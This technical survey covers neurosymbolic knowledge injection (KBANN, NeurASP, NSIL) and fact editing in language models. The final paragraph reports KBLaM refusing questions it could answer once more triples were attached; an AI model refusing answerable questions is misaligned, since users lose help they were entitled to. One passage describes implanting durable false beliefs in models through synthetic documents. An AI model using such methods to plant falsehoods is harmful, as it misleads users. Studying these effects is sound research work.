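A more compact arrangement uses some neurons to identify the objects and others to give the truth value. In an example by Odense and d'Avila Garcez, two neurons identify one of four objects and two more show whether it has each of two properties. The four neurons cover eight atoms, but only two at a time. If each object is represented by a longer list of numbers, the same network can accept objects that were not in its training data, and it tends to give similar answers for similar objects.

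The drawback is that nobody can tell by inspection whether a rule holds for every object, and a training program can check it only on the examples it tries. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb attribute the shift from encoding rules in weights to encoding them in loss functions to this problem, since networks could directly represent only fragments of first-order logic.

According to a theorem in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, if a first-order program's $T_P$ operator is continuous in a suitable sense, some network approximates it as closely as one likes. But the theorem provides no method for building that network from a given program.

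### Whether rules from the data can add anything

Even a perfect encoding may not improve a network. d'Avila Garcez and Odense require that inserted knowledge agree with the data and provide information "not easily gleaned from the data itself". To support this, they treat the training labels as facts and define a model of those facts as any labelling of all possible inputs that agrees with them. With two styles and ten unlabelled photographs, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such labellings. Logic alone doesn't determine which one is chosen, so the choice depends on the learning method and any added rules.

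If every labelling that fits the data already satisfies the new rules, adding the rules changes nothing, at least when the loss measures distance from the allowed labellings. If the rules exclude some labellings, and the correct one satisfies them, then ideally

$$P_{\text{with rules}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{P_{\text{data only}}(\text{correct})}{P_{\text{data only}}(\text{rules satisfied})}.$$

If half of all training runs on the data alone end in a labelling that satisfies the rules, adding the rules to training doubles the chance of reaching the correct labelling. If 95% of runs already do, the chance rises by a factor of only 1.05. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that real training may not follow this formula, since extra rules can change the loss in unpredictable ways and even make the correct labelling less likely.

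d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe the cycle of inserting knowledge into a network and extracting rules from it, but they don't apply their condition to the extracted rules. Applied to a data-built knowledge base, the condition becomes a serious objection to encoding it. A list of facts copied from the training labels is strictly redundant, because every labelling that fits the data already satisfies it. A general rule is different. "Every monument with a pointed arch is Gothic" also covers photographs outside the collection, so it does exclude some labellings. But if a program extracted the rule from a trained network, at least one network has already learned it from the data, and another network trained on the same data will probably learn it too. The share of runs that satisfy the rule is then close to 1 and the gain is close to nothing.

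A network that fully satisfies the extracted rule, like the second network in Bennetot and colleagues' 2019 proposal, can never reach the correct labelling if the rule is false.

The best reply to the objection is that experts can correct the knowledge base. When an expert deletes a rule about the sky or adds one about the lungs, the edit adds information that the labels didn't contain. The benefit then comes from the expert's edits, and the rules the expert left alone will probably add little.

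One could also reply that extraction simplifies. A short set of rules leaves out many of the network's odd exceptions, some of which are probably errors. d'Avila Garcez and Odense's model gives a reason to expect only a modest gain from this. They assume that learning favours simple labellings, and give each labelling a weight that is larger the simpler it is. If $Z$ is the total weight of the labellings that fit the data and $Z_{\text{ex}}$ is the weight of those that the rules exclude, the chance of the correct labelling grows by a factor of

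$$1 + \frac{Z_{\text{ex}}}{Z - Z_{\text{ex}}}.$$

Excluding wrong labellings that hold half the weight doubles the chance of the correct one, and excluding a tenth of the weight raises it by about 11%. Labellings with odd exceptions are complicated and have little weight to begin with, so excluding them helps little. The most valuable rules exclude simple wrong labellings, such as one that classifies every grey building as Gothic. Rules that faithfully describe a network relying on grey stone can't exclude that labelling.

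Transfer to a smaller dataset avoids the objection more directly, because whether the rules are redundant depends on the new network's training data. Rules extracted from 1,500 photographs may provide a network trained on fifty with a lot of information it couldn't have learned from those fifty alone. But the rules must also hold for the new buildings, and a rule learned from Spanish facades may fail elsewhere.

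Odense and d'Avila Garcez mention reasons other than accuracy for encoding rules, namely faster training, lower resource use and compliance with constraints. Compliance could matter for explanation. In the chest X-ray study by Ngan and colleagues, the extracted rules and the network disagreed on 1.8% of the images, so the rules couldn't explain the network's answers for those images. Training the network to follow the extracted rules might remove the disagreement without improving accuracy, but agreement alone wouldn't show that the network used the stated reasons.

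## Experiments that train networks with a knowledge base

In several experiments, training a network with rules improved its results on new data, mostly when labelled examples were scarce. But the trained networks did not always follow the rules, and one of the best-known systems succeeded by departing from them.

### KBANN and the DNA rules that recognised nothing

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) tested KBANN, a system that translates hand-written expert rules into a network's starting weights and then trains all or most of those weights on examples. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The fourteen rules, which a colleague took from the biological literature, define a promoter as a sequence with a suitable "contact" region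 and "conformation", and specify which letters must appear at which positions.

These rules were so strict that none of the 106 sequences met the full definition, and a program that applied the rules alone would reject every promoter. KBANN's network starts with the same behaviour, but it has extra connections with weights close to zero, which training can strengthen if the rules have left out something useful.

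*A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) gives the error counts. Each learning method trained on 105 of the 106 sequences and classified the remaining one, repeating this until it had classified every sequence.

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary network | 8 |
| A biologist's hand-built method | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour (compares with the most similar known sequences) | 13 |
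| ID3 (learns a decision tree) | 19 |
| Rules alone | 53 |

KBANN, the ordinary network and ID3 all classified their training sequences perfectly, so they differed only in how well they generalised.

KBANN made four fewer errors than the ordinary network, which isn't much evidence that it is better. Suppose KBANN's four errors were all among the ordinary network's eight. If the two methods were equally good, all four disagreements would favour KBANN one time in sixteen. Towell and Shavlik report 99.5% confidence in KBANN's advantage on this task, but their test seems to compare repeated training runs on the same 106 sequences. If so, it shows that the advantage persists when the networks are retrained, not that it would hold on new sequences. Shavlik also mentions that the rules came from literature that describes these sequences, so they may have carried some information about the test cases.

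The evidence is stronger for small training sets. Towell and Shavlik set aside 26 sequences for testing and trained on growing portions of the other 80. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's with few examples and about 4 points lower with all 80. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within 5 points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

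KBANN's advantage over an ordinary network apparently depended on having both the intermediate concepts, such as "contact", and starting weights that already tied them to the right letters. A network with KBANN's connections but random starting weights did no better than an ordinary one. An ordinary network improved when it was connected mainly to the DNA positions used in the rules, but it was still significantly worse than KBANN.

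A second task shows that rules can slightly reduce accuracy when data are plentiful. The task was to classify 3,190 sequences as containing one of two kinds of splice junction, the boundaries at which a cell cuts out unneeded DNA, or neither. The rules alone classified 61% of the sequences correctly, mainly by answering "neither", and they found only 40% of one kind of junction and 3% of the other. With few examples, KBANN again led the ordinary network by about 20 points. With the largest training set, of about 2,400 examples, it was 2 points worse. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules were too sparse to help much, or that they kept the network from finding a quite different and better solution.

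### Whether KBANN's networks kept the rules

On the promoter task, a network had to contradict the rules to classify accurately. KBANN made four errors in all, so it must have accepted at least 49 of the 53 promoters that the rules reject. The rules served as a starting point for the network, but the unchanged rules could not explain its answers after training.

Training had to overcome a network that began with confident mistakes. Suppose it gives a promoter an output of 0.01 when the right answer is 1. With a squared-error loss, the correction signal at the output neuron is

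$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times (1 - 0.01) \approx 0.01,$$

which hardly changes the weights. Towell and Shavlik used the cross-entropy loss instead, for which the signal is 0.99, about a hundred times larger.

An engineer who wants the network to stay near its rules can add a penalty for moving the weights. Towell and Shavlik tried

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^{\text{start}})^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^{\text{start}})^2},$$

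where $w_i^{\text{start}}$ is the value that the rules gave to weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 1 adds 0.5 to the sum, and moving it by 10 adds 0.99. A network can therefore abandon one condition completely for the price of two small adjustments, which favours leaving most weights alone and changing a few a lot. That should make the trained network easier to read, but they left the penalty out of the experiments they report. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, recommends the same general idea, letting weights decay towards their starting values and not towards zero. For splice junctions, Towell and Shavlik froze the weights that encoded mere definitions, such as the letter Y standing for "C or T".

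### Damaging the rules on purpose

Towell and Shavlik also made the promoter rules worse at random and compared the resulting networks with an ordinary one.

| Damage to the rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding irrelevant conditions | KBANN still ahead with one added for every two originals |
| Dropping conditions | KBANN falls behind after losing about 25% |
| Reversing conditions ("has A" becomes "does not have A") | KBANN behind at 30% |
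| Deleting whole rules | KBANN ahead up to about 10% |
| Adding random rules | Little effect |

Training can weaken an irrelevant condition already in the network more easily than it can find a missing one among hundreds of near-zero connections. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the added rules probably never applied to any sequence. A random rule had four conditions on average, and a given letter matches by chance one time in four, so such a rule applies to about one sequence in $4^4 = 256$. Towell and Shavlik concluded that it is better to include a doubtful rule than to omit it, but that an entirely false rule is worse than none.

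This tolerance depends on training examples that contradict the bad rule. Randomly damaged rules about DNA contradict many training examples, but a false rule extracted from a network, such as "grey buildings are Gothic", may agree with every training photograph. KBANN's results are therefore weak evidence of how training would affect errors in a knowledge base built from the training data.

### Using a rule to compute the loss

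A rule can also stay outside the network and determine what the network is trained to output. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) uses one such system, NeurASP, as a component. In a standard test, the network receives pictures of two handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. The network classifies each picture separately, and a program adds the results.

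If the label is 3, the digits must be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. NeurASP adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the permitted combinations. For pictures $X$ with label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sum_{Z \text{ gives } y}\ \prod_i p(z_i \mid x_i),$$

where $Z$ is a combination of digits and $p(z_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that picture $x_i$ shows digit $z_i$. The semantic loss has the same form, except that here the permitted combinations depend on the label.

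Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second picture | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The four permitted combinations have probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.01, which add up to 0.37, so the loss is 0.99. The combination "2 and 1" accounts for 81% of that total, so training pushes hardest towards it. The network learns quickly if that reading is right, but otherwise it becomes more confident in a mistake until other pairs correct it.

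NeurASP got 97.6% of new sums right with 24,000 training pairs and 91.5% with 1,200. A comparison system whose network had first learned from individually labelled digits scored 97.5% and 91.5%. For this task, giving the system the rule for addition worked about as well as labelling every digit. The program always does the adding, even after training, so any mistake comes from misreading a digit.

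### Logic Tensor Networks and wrong labels

Logic Tensor Networks also use rules in training, but they treat both labels and rules as statements that should be as true as possible. According to Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, work with these networks and a related method, Semantic Based Regularization, has shown that background knowledge can improve results and make up for noisy or scarce data.

A simple case from a collection like PASCAL-Part shows how this can work. Suppose an annotator has labelled a car "cat" by mistake, the network is certain that the object has a wheel, and a rule states that nothing with a wheel is a cat. Let $c$ be the network's score for "cat". The label is true to degree $c$. Under one common version of fuzzy logic, the rule is true to degree $1 - c$. If training maximises the sum, it maximises

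$$c + (1 - c) = 1,$$

which doesn't depend on $c$ at all. The rule cancels the wrong label, and the correctly labelled cars decide the matter.

By the same arithmetic, a wrong rule cancels good evidence from a correct label. Rules about parts also can't correct every kind of mistake. In PASCAL-Part, cows and sheep have the same list of parts, so no such rule would conflict with a cow labelled "sheep".

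### SHAP-Backprop and the expert graph

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues added a method called SHAP-Backprop to EXPLANet to penalise contributions that conflict with the experts' scheme. The error $\beta$ is the size of the conflicting contribution, or 0 if there is no conflict. After each pass through the training data, the method trains a classifier on the detected parts and recalculates $\beta$ for each photograph's correct style.

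The method then gives more weight to the detector's mistakes where these errors are large. If $\ell_{ik}$ is the ordinary loss for box $k$ in photograph $i$, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{SHAP}} = \sum_i \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, \ell_{ik}, \qquad \alpha_{ik} = 1 + \beta_{ik} \ \text{ or } \ \alpha_{ik} = e^{\beta_{ik}}.$$

The first formula for $\alpha$ is linear and the second is exponential. For an error of 0.3, the linear formula multiplies the loss by 1.3 and the exponential formula by 1.35. Each box can have its own weight, or all the boxes in a photograph can take the largest weight among them. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call the second option instance weighting.

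To measure the result, they draw a graph for each test photograph that links each detected part to every style it counted towards, and each missing part to every style its absence counted against. SHAP GED is the average number of mismatches between these graphs and the relevant portion of the experts' graph, so lower is better.

| Weighting | MonuMAI accuracy | MonuMAI SHAP GED | PASCAL-Part accuracy | PASCAL-Part SHAP GED |
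|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.93 | 82.4% | 0.45 |
| Linear, by box | 86.3% | 0.69 | 79.7% | 0.65 |
| Exponential, by box | 88.6% | 1.16 | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| Linear, by instance | 87.2% | 0.55 | 80.3% | 0.42 |
| Exponential, by instance | 88.6% | 1.09 | 82.7% | 0.56 |

Linear instance weighting brought the MonuMAI network's explanations much closer to the experts' scheme, although about one mismatch remained for every two photographs. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.2%, a gain of one photograph if the test set had 219, as the scores suggest. The two most accurate settings classified four more photographs correctly than the baseline but also had more mismatches. On PASCAL-Part, three of the four settings increased the mismatches, and the fourth reduced them by only 0.03 while accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

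Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that exponential weighting concentrates on a few extreme errors, whereas SHAP GED counts every mismatch equally. A contribution of 0.04 towards the wrong style does count as much as one of 0.4. But the two kinds of weight are nearly the same for small errors, and even at the largest possible error, 1, they are only 2 and 2.7. So small a difference seems unlikely to double the mismatches from 0.55 to 1.09 by itself. Chance differences between training runs could plausibly explain the change instead, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues themselves point to randomness in the training. They give one figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement a second run would reproduce.

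Another problem is that the extra weight is put on the detector, although it is the classifier that counts a pointed arch towards Baroque. If the detector has correctly found a pointed arch, giving that photograph more weight in the detector's training does not directly change how the classifier uses the arch. The method should work best when bad reasons come from bad detections. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the classifier but did not try it.

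On PASCAL-Part, they again blame the shared label for human and animal legs. If the detector finds sheep's legs behind a person, the scheme accepts the result because legs are typical of people. That rule is true, but it does not distinguish human legs from animal legs, so the scheme misses the mistake.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The rules in these experiments all use concepts such as "leg" or "the digit 2". Without labels for these concepts, a network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it answers correctly but gives the concepts the wrong meanings. The smallest example uses XOR, the rule that the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

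Suppose a network reads pictures of handwritten 0s and 1s, a program applies XOR to its readings, and the training labels give only the final answer. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True digits | Correct answer | Digits as the network reads them | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

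A network that swaps the digits 0 and 1 still answers every example correctly, even though it misidentifies every digit. The loss is the same for the correct and swapped readings, so training on more examples of this kind won't favor the correct one. If the weights for the network's two outputs are initialized randomly in the same way, neither reading has an advantage, and about half of all successful training runs should end with the digits swapped. Every explanation from such a run would be false. For example, the explanation might be "the answer is 1 because the first digit is 1 and the second is 0" when the first digit is 0 and the second is 1.

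A shortcut can be harmless until the task changes. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the correct XOR for every pair of digits. If the program applies XOR to three digits in turn, the answer is always wrong, because swapping all three digits reverses the result. If a developer reuses the network with the rule "both digits are 1", it fails on two of the four combinations.

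Whether a shortcut exists depends on both the rule and the data. With addition, a pair of identical digits settles the matter. If the network reads the digit $a$ as $f(a)$, the label requires

$$f(a) + f(a) = 2a,$$

so $f(a) = a$. But suppose every training pair has one even and one odd digit. The network could then read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. It would read 2 and 5 as 3 and 4, which still add up to 7. Given 2 and 4, which it never saw together in training, it would read 3 and 5 and answer 8.

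These examples suggest that a developer can add training cases that exclude the alternative meanings, such as pairs of identical digits. Adding a second task that uses the same concepts can also help. For example, labels for "both digits are 1" rule out swapping 0 and 1 in XOR. Labelling some of the concepts is the most direct remedy, although a network might memorise a handful of labelled pictures as exceptions. If none of these is possible, training several networks from different starting points can at least reveal the problem. If the networks agree on the answers but disagree on the digits, the task labels haven't fixed what the concepts mean.

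### Learning the rules and the network together

Cunnington and colleagues' own system, NSIL (Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner), learns its rules from the same examples that train the network, whereas people supplied the rules for the systems above. Its knowledge base is therefore built from the training data. A developer provides the list of possible concepts, such as the digits 0 to 9, and the building blocks for rules, such as "even" and "+". The training examples have labels only for the final answer, not for individual pictures.

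NSIL begins with a short set of rules that can produce every label in the training data. It trains the network for one pass as if those rules were correct, then revises the rules and repeats. The first rules may well be wrong, so each revision takes into account how badly the current rules performed.

Cunnington and colleagues give an example in which the current rules wrongly allow three digit pairs to produce the label 3, namely (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The system gets only 5% of the cases with that label right, and the network reads those pictures as 1 and 2 with 75% confidence. NSIL divides the 95% failure rate among the three pairs. New rules that still turn (0, 4) or (2, 3) into 3 pay a penalty of about 32 for each, and rules that don't turn (1, 2) into 3 pay a penalty of 75. The rule learner then looks for the rules $H$ that minimise

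$$|H| + \sum_{e \text{ violated by } H} W(e),$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the rules and $W(e)$ is the penalty for violating example $e$.

In one test, the system was trained on sequences of two to five digits with their totals and had to learn how to add up a list. It found the correct rule, which is to add the first two numbers and repeat until one is left. Its network then recognized single digits with 98.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for Meta-Abd, the closest earlier system. On lists of 100 digits, which typically add up to around 450, its totals were off by 4.0 on average and Meta-Abd's by 6.6.

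Another task used a less familiar rule: the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. NSIL learned this rule and reached 98.2% accuracy with 24,000 training pairs and 95.1% with 1,200, about the same as NeurASP, which was given the rule. On ordinary addition, NSIL matched NeurASP with 24,000 pairs but scored lower with 1,200 (87.8% against 91.5%). NSIL was also more accurate than ordinary networks trained on the same labels, though those networks learned faster.

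When Cunnington and colleagues removed the penalties for past failures, the system did worse on the even-and-odd task, where its first rules were wrong. On addition, where the first rules happened to be right, the penalties made no difference when data was plentiful and slowed learning when it was scarce. Revising the rules is therefore most useful when the first ones are wrong, which is probably the usual case outside experiments.

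Cunnington and colleagues also checked whether the network recognised the concepts correctly. With the full training set for addition, it read 98.9% of digits correctly, so it had not learned a shortcut. In a harder task, the system had to decide whether at most two items are enough to include one from every group in a collection. For the groups {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, the items 1 and 4 are enough. In a variant of the task, the answer is always "no" if there are three or more groups and item 1 appears anywhere. With photographs of clothing standing in for the items, the network recognised 89.7% of them in the standard task and 89.4% in the variant, but its answers were right 87.5% and 95.4% of the time, respectively. Cunnington and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut, because misreading any photograph as item 1 is enough to produce a correct "no".

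NSIL learned its rules from the training examples, and the rules helped, but it also used information from outside the data, so it doesn't refute the objection that rules learned from the data can't add anything to them. People supplied the building blocks for the rules, including "plus nine", which is half of the even-and-odd rule. The preference for short rules also came from outside the data. A learner that considers only short formulas made of suitable parts excludes nearly all the wrong answers before it sees an example. Cunnington and colleagues tested larger sets of building blocks and still got the correct rule, but the largest set increased the time needed from about 8 minutes to 16 hours. All their images were small pictures of single digits or clothes, and they leave more complex images to future work.

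### The loop proposed in 2019

In 2019, Bennetot and colleagues proposed extracting a knowledge base from one network, training a second network with it, and having a reasoner produce the final answer with an explanation. None of these experiments tests the full proposal.

KBANN follows much of the same process as the 2019 loop, but in a different order. In separate work on extraction, Towell and Shavlik describe inserting rules into a network, training it, and extracting the revised rules. Their extraction method groups similar weights. In Shavlik's example, a neuron has a threshold of 11, three inputs with weights of about 6.1, and four with weights of about 1.1. Any two of the large-weight inputs total 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, while one of them plus all four small-weight inputs totals only 10.5. The small-weight inputs therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least two of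 the three". But the process begins with expert rules, and Shavlik notes that the extraction method works well only on networks that started from rules, because their weights fall into a few clear groups. The method is weakest on ordinary networks, and the 2019 loop begins with one.

Ciatto and colleagues, who also reviewed 117 methods for putting symbolic knowledge into networks and other learned models, propose a similar loop called "train-extract-fix-inject". A data scientist trains a model, extracts its rules, corrects the wrong ones and puts the corrected rules back. The 2019 proposal lacked this human correction. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that the loop could help debug models, based on what extraction and injection can each do separately.

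Two systems come closer in practice. The bias-correction system by Padalkar and colleagues alternates between extraction and retraining, but its penalty acts on the unwanted filters and doesn't require the network to follow the rest of the extracted rules. NSIL satisfies both 2019 requirements in a sense, since its rules emerge partly from what the network has learned and then constrain its further training. But NSIL learns the network and the rules together from the start, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer extracts rules from a finished network and imposes them on another.

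A direct test would train three networks on the same data, one without rules, one with the extracted rules, and one with those rules corrected by an expert. Comparing the first two would show whether a knowledge base built from the data helps by itself, and comparing the second and third would show how much of any benefit comes from the expert's corrections.

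## Experiments that write facts and rules into language models

A large language model is a transformer with billions of weights, trained to predict the next word of a text. Its weights encode many facts, and developers often want to add or correct facts without retraining the model from scratch. Attempts to do this are the largest test so far of encoding knowledge in a network, although most use models far smaller than the strongest current ones.

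Suppose a developer wants to write into a language model the fact that Lena Hart, an invented person, has become a citizen of Japan. Getting the model to repeat the fact is easy. It is harder to make the model draw the consequences, such as naming Japan's head of state when a user asks for the head of state of Hart's country, and to preserve its other abilities, such as recalling other people's citizenships, doing maths and writing code. A reasoner would do both automatically, because it combines a new triple with the existing ones and leaves those unchanged. A language model has no separate reasoner, so its weights have to store the facts and also do the reasoner's work.

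### Three ways to write in a fact

Fine-tuning trains the model further on sentences that state the fact. It can change every weight, but many experiments use LoRA, a version that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them.

Weight editing changes selected weights by calculation. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) traces the approach to two methods, ROME and MEMIT, which treat a layer of the model as a lookup table. When the model processes the name "Lena Hart", the layer receives a list of numbers $k$, the key, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. The result is a value that later layers use to answer questions about her. The editor finds a value $v^*$ that leads to the answer "Japan" and solves for a small change $\Delta$ such that

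$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v^*.$$

The change also affects other facts with similar keys. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains a later method, AlphaEdit, which adds the condition $\Delta K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ holds the keys of facts to preserve. Suppose each key has two numbers, and the key is (0.6, 0.8) for Hart and (1, 0) for a fact to preserve. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the weights for one output would raise that output by 1 for Hart, but also by 0.6 for the preserved fact. Adding (0, 1.25) instead would raise it by 1 for Hart and leave it unchanged for the preserved fact.

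The knowledge base can also stay outside the original weights. In Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), *KBLaM*, a sentence encoder turns "The citizenship of Lena Hart" into a key and "Japan" into a value, and small trained adapters convert both into the model's own format. A transformer's attention layers let each word draw on earlier words. KBLaM lets the words of a question draw on the triples as well:

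$$\tilde{y}_n = \frac{\sum_m e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}}\,\tilde{v}_m + \sum_i e^{w_{n,i}}\,v_i}{\sum_m e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}} + \sum_i e^{w_{n,i}}}.$$

Here $\tilde{w}_{n,m}$ measures how well word $n$ matches the key of triple $m$, $\tilde{v}_m$ is that triple's value, and the terms with $i$ are the model's usual attention to the text. With no triples attached, the formula gives the original model. A developer can correct a fact by replacing one key and value.

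### Reversed facts

Early experiments showed that models fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) credits Berglund and colleagues with naming this the reversal curse. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), weight editing has the same problem.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether models fail to reverse facts because they lack the ability or because fine-tuning doesn't make use of that ability. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities, some of whom appeared only with the name before the description. The model had to choose the right name for a description from four options, so random guessing would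 have been right 25% of the time. It was almost always wrong because it preferred names that had come after descriptions in training. When the researchers put the same examples in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right.

They then had the model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training data, and fine-tuned on these as well. This worked about as well as the prompt. The result qualifies the objection that statements already implied by the data can't add anything to a network. All the reversals followed from the training data, but a model trained in the ordinary way got almost none of them right, so stating them could add a lot.

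A second dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in nonsense words. For example, the model had to conclude from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" that gruds are rony. Prompting again did better overall, but by a smaller margin, and fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, perhaps because other documents supported the same conclusions. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only the parent category. Even prompting helped little with these, though a reasoner would answer them easily by passing down the parent's properties. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the prompt than with ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including those that required combining two statements.

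Researchers disagree about what a model learns when training does enable it to reverse facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a model with a billion weights and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50%. They see this as a way to encourage models to learn higher-level rules. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied different fixes and found signs that the models had stored the two directions of a fact separately. A knowledge base needs to store only one direction and a rule for reversing it.

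### Consequences that depend on a second fact

The question about Hart's head of state requires two facts, her citizenship and the name of Japan's head of state. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested such questions on three models with seven or eight billion weights, writing one new fact into a model at a time. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. After fine-tuning, they could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time but answered 30% of 213 two-step questions correctly. With their original knowledge, they had answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains of facts.

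Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" near its final layers, while the second step needs that information in the middle layers. To test this, Shi took the internal numbers the original model produces for the country's name in a neutral sentence and used them to replace the fine-tuned model's numbers at the end of the phrase for the person's country. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. Inserting an unrelated name gave at most 20%.

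Shi's method, LEGIBLE, therefore adds a penalty to fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the list of numbers in layer $t$ for a description $d$, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's list for the object $o$, Japan. Another penalty keeps the lists for a few other people unchanged. CaKE, which appears in the table of results for Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tunes the model on reasoning exercises that another language model wrote.

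| Method | Two-step questions right | Similar facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54% | | |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

LEGIBLE made the new facts more usable than the model's own, but writing in a single fact still made the model lose a third of its similar facts. The three models edited with AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of similar and unrelated facts and answered 46% to 53% of the two-step questions. They got only 2% to 12% of questions right when the question didn't name the subject of the edited fact, so AlphaEdit would be unlikely to help with a question that identified Hart only as the author of some book.

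In another test, Shi wrote twenty facts into the model at once. On Llama-3-8B, LEGIBLE answered 49% of two-step questions, compared with 17% for fine-tuning. The figure was 67% when the question named the intermediate entity. Even here, the second fact was always one the model already knew. The new facts in an inserted knowledge base would also need to combine with one another.

### Facts taught through thousands of documents

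Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked at less direct consequences in *Believe It or Not*. They wrote 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared prompting, AlphaEdit and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

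Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false facts in such tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to. The prompted models often dropped a false fact when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it, while the models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was obviously false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the facts held up less well in arguments than those taught by training on documents.

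Some of the success with documents may come from recall. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from descriptions that included possible implications of each fact, so the training text may have stated some of the consequences they tested. The model could also use a fact inconsistently. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used this law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A reasoner would apply the law in both cases. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, not connected systems of beliefs.

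### Damage to other abilities

Early methods for editing a model's weights often damaged the model when developers applied many edits in a row. *FedAlphaEdit* describes a gradual loss of unrelated knowledge and general language ability. AlphaEdit's condition should in theory prevent this loss, and *UniEdit* (2025) found that the condition made weight editing much more robust to large numbers of edits. GRACE, which stores edits separately and retrieves them when needed, barely declined, but its edits hardly carried over to related questions.

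AlphaEdit's guarantee holds only if $K_0$ covers everything worth preserving, but developers estimate $K_0$ from a sample of text. In the example with two numbers, suppose the preserved fact's true key is (0.98, 0.2) instead of (1, 0). The edit (0, 1.25) then changes the fact's output by 0.25, and further edits can add to the error. *BetaEdit* (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B and found that AlphaEdit disturbed old knowledge more and more, often more than MEMIT did. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit was stable on two models, but on Qwen3 the results depended on the sample. Its maths and coding scores fell to almost zero with a sample from Wikipedia and stayed near their original level with a different sample.

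Fine-tuning can also cause forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the same model. The first is given an example answer in its prompt. The second generates its own answers without the example and is trained to match the first copy's predictions on them. They tested the method on three skills and on articles about natural disasters in 2025, and reported that the model learned better and forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) also found less forgetting, but found that ordinary fine-tuning learned more on most tasks. The evidence that self-distillation reduces forgetting therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it improves learning.

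### Results with attached knowledge bases

KBLaM avoids much of this risk because the original weights don't change. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues attached more than 10,000 triples to Llama 3 8B after training the adapters on invented ones. The model answered questions about new invented triples about as well as when the triples were written out in the prompt, although memory limits restricted that comparison to 200 triples. Its answers were worse for triples from Enron's company emails, which looked very different from the training data. With more triples attached, the model refused more questions it could have answered.

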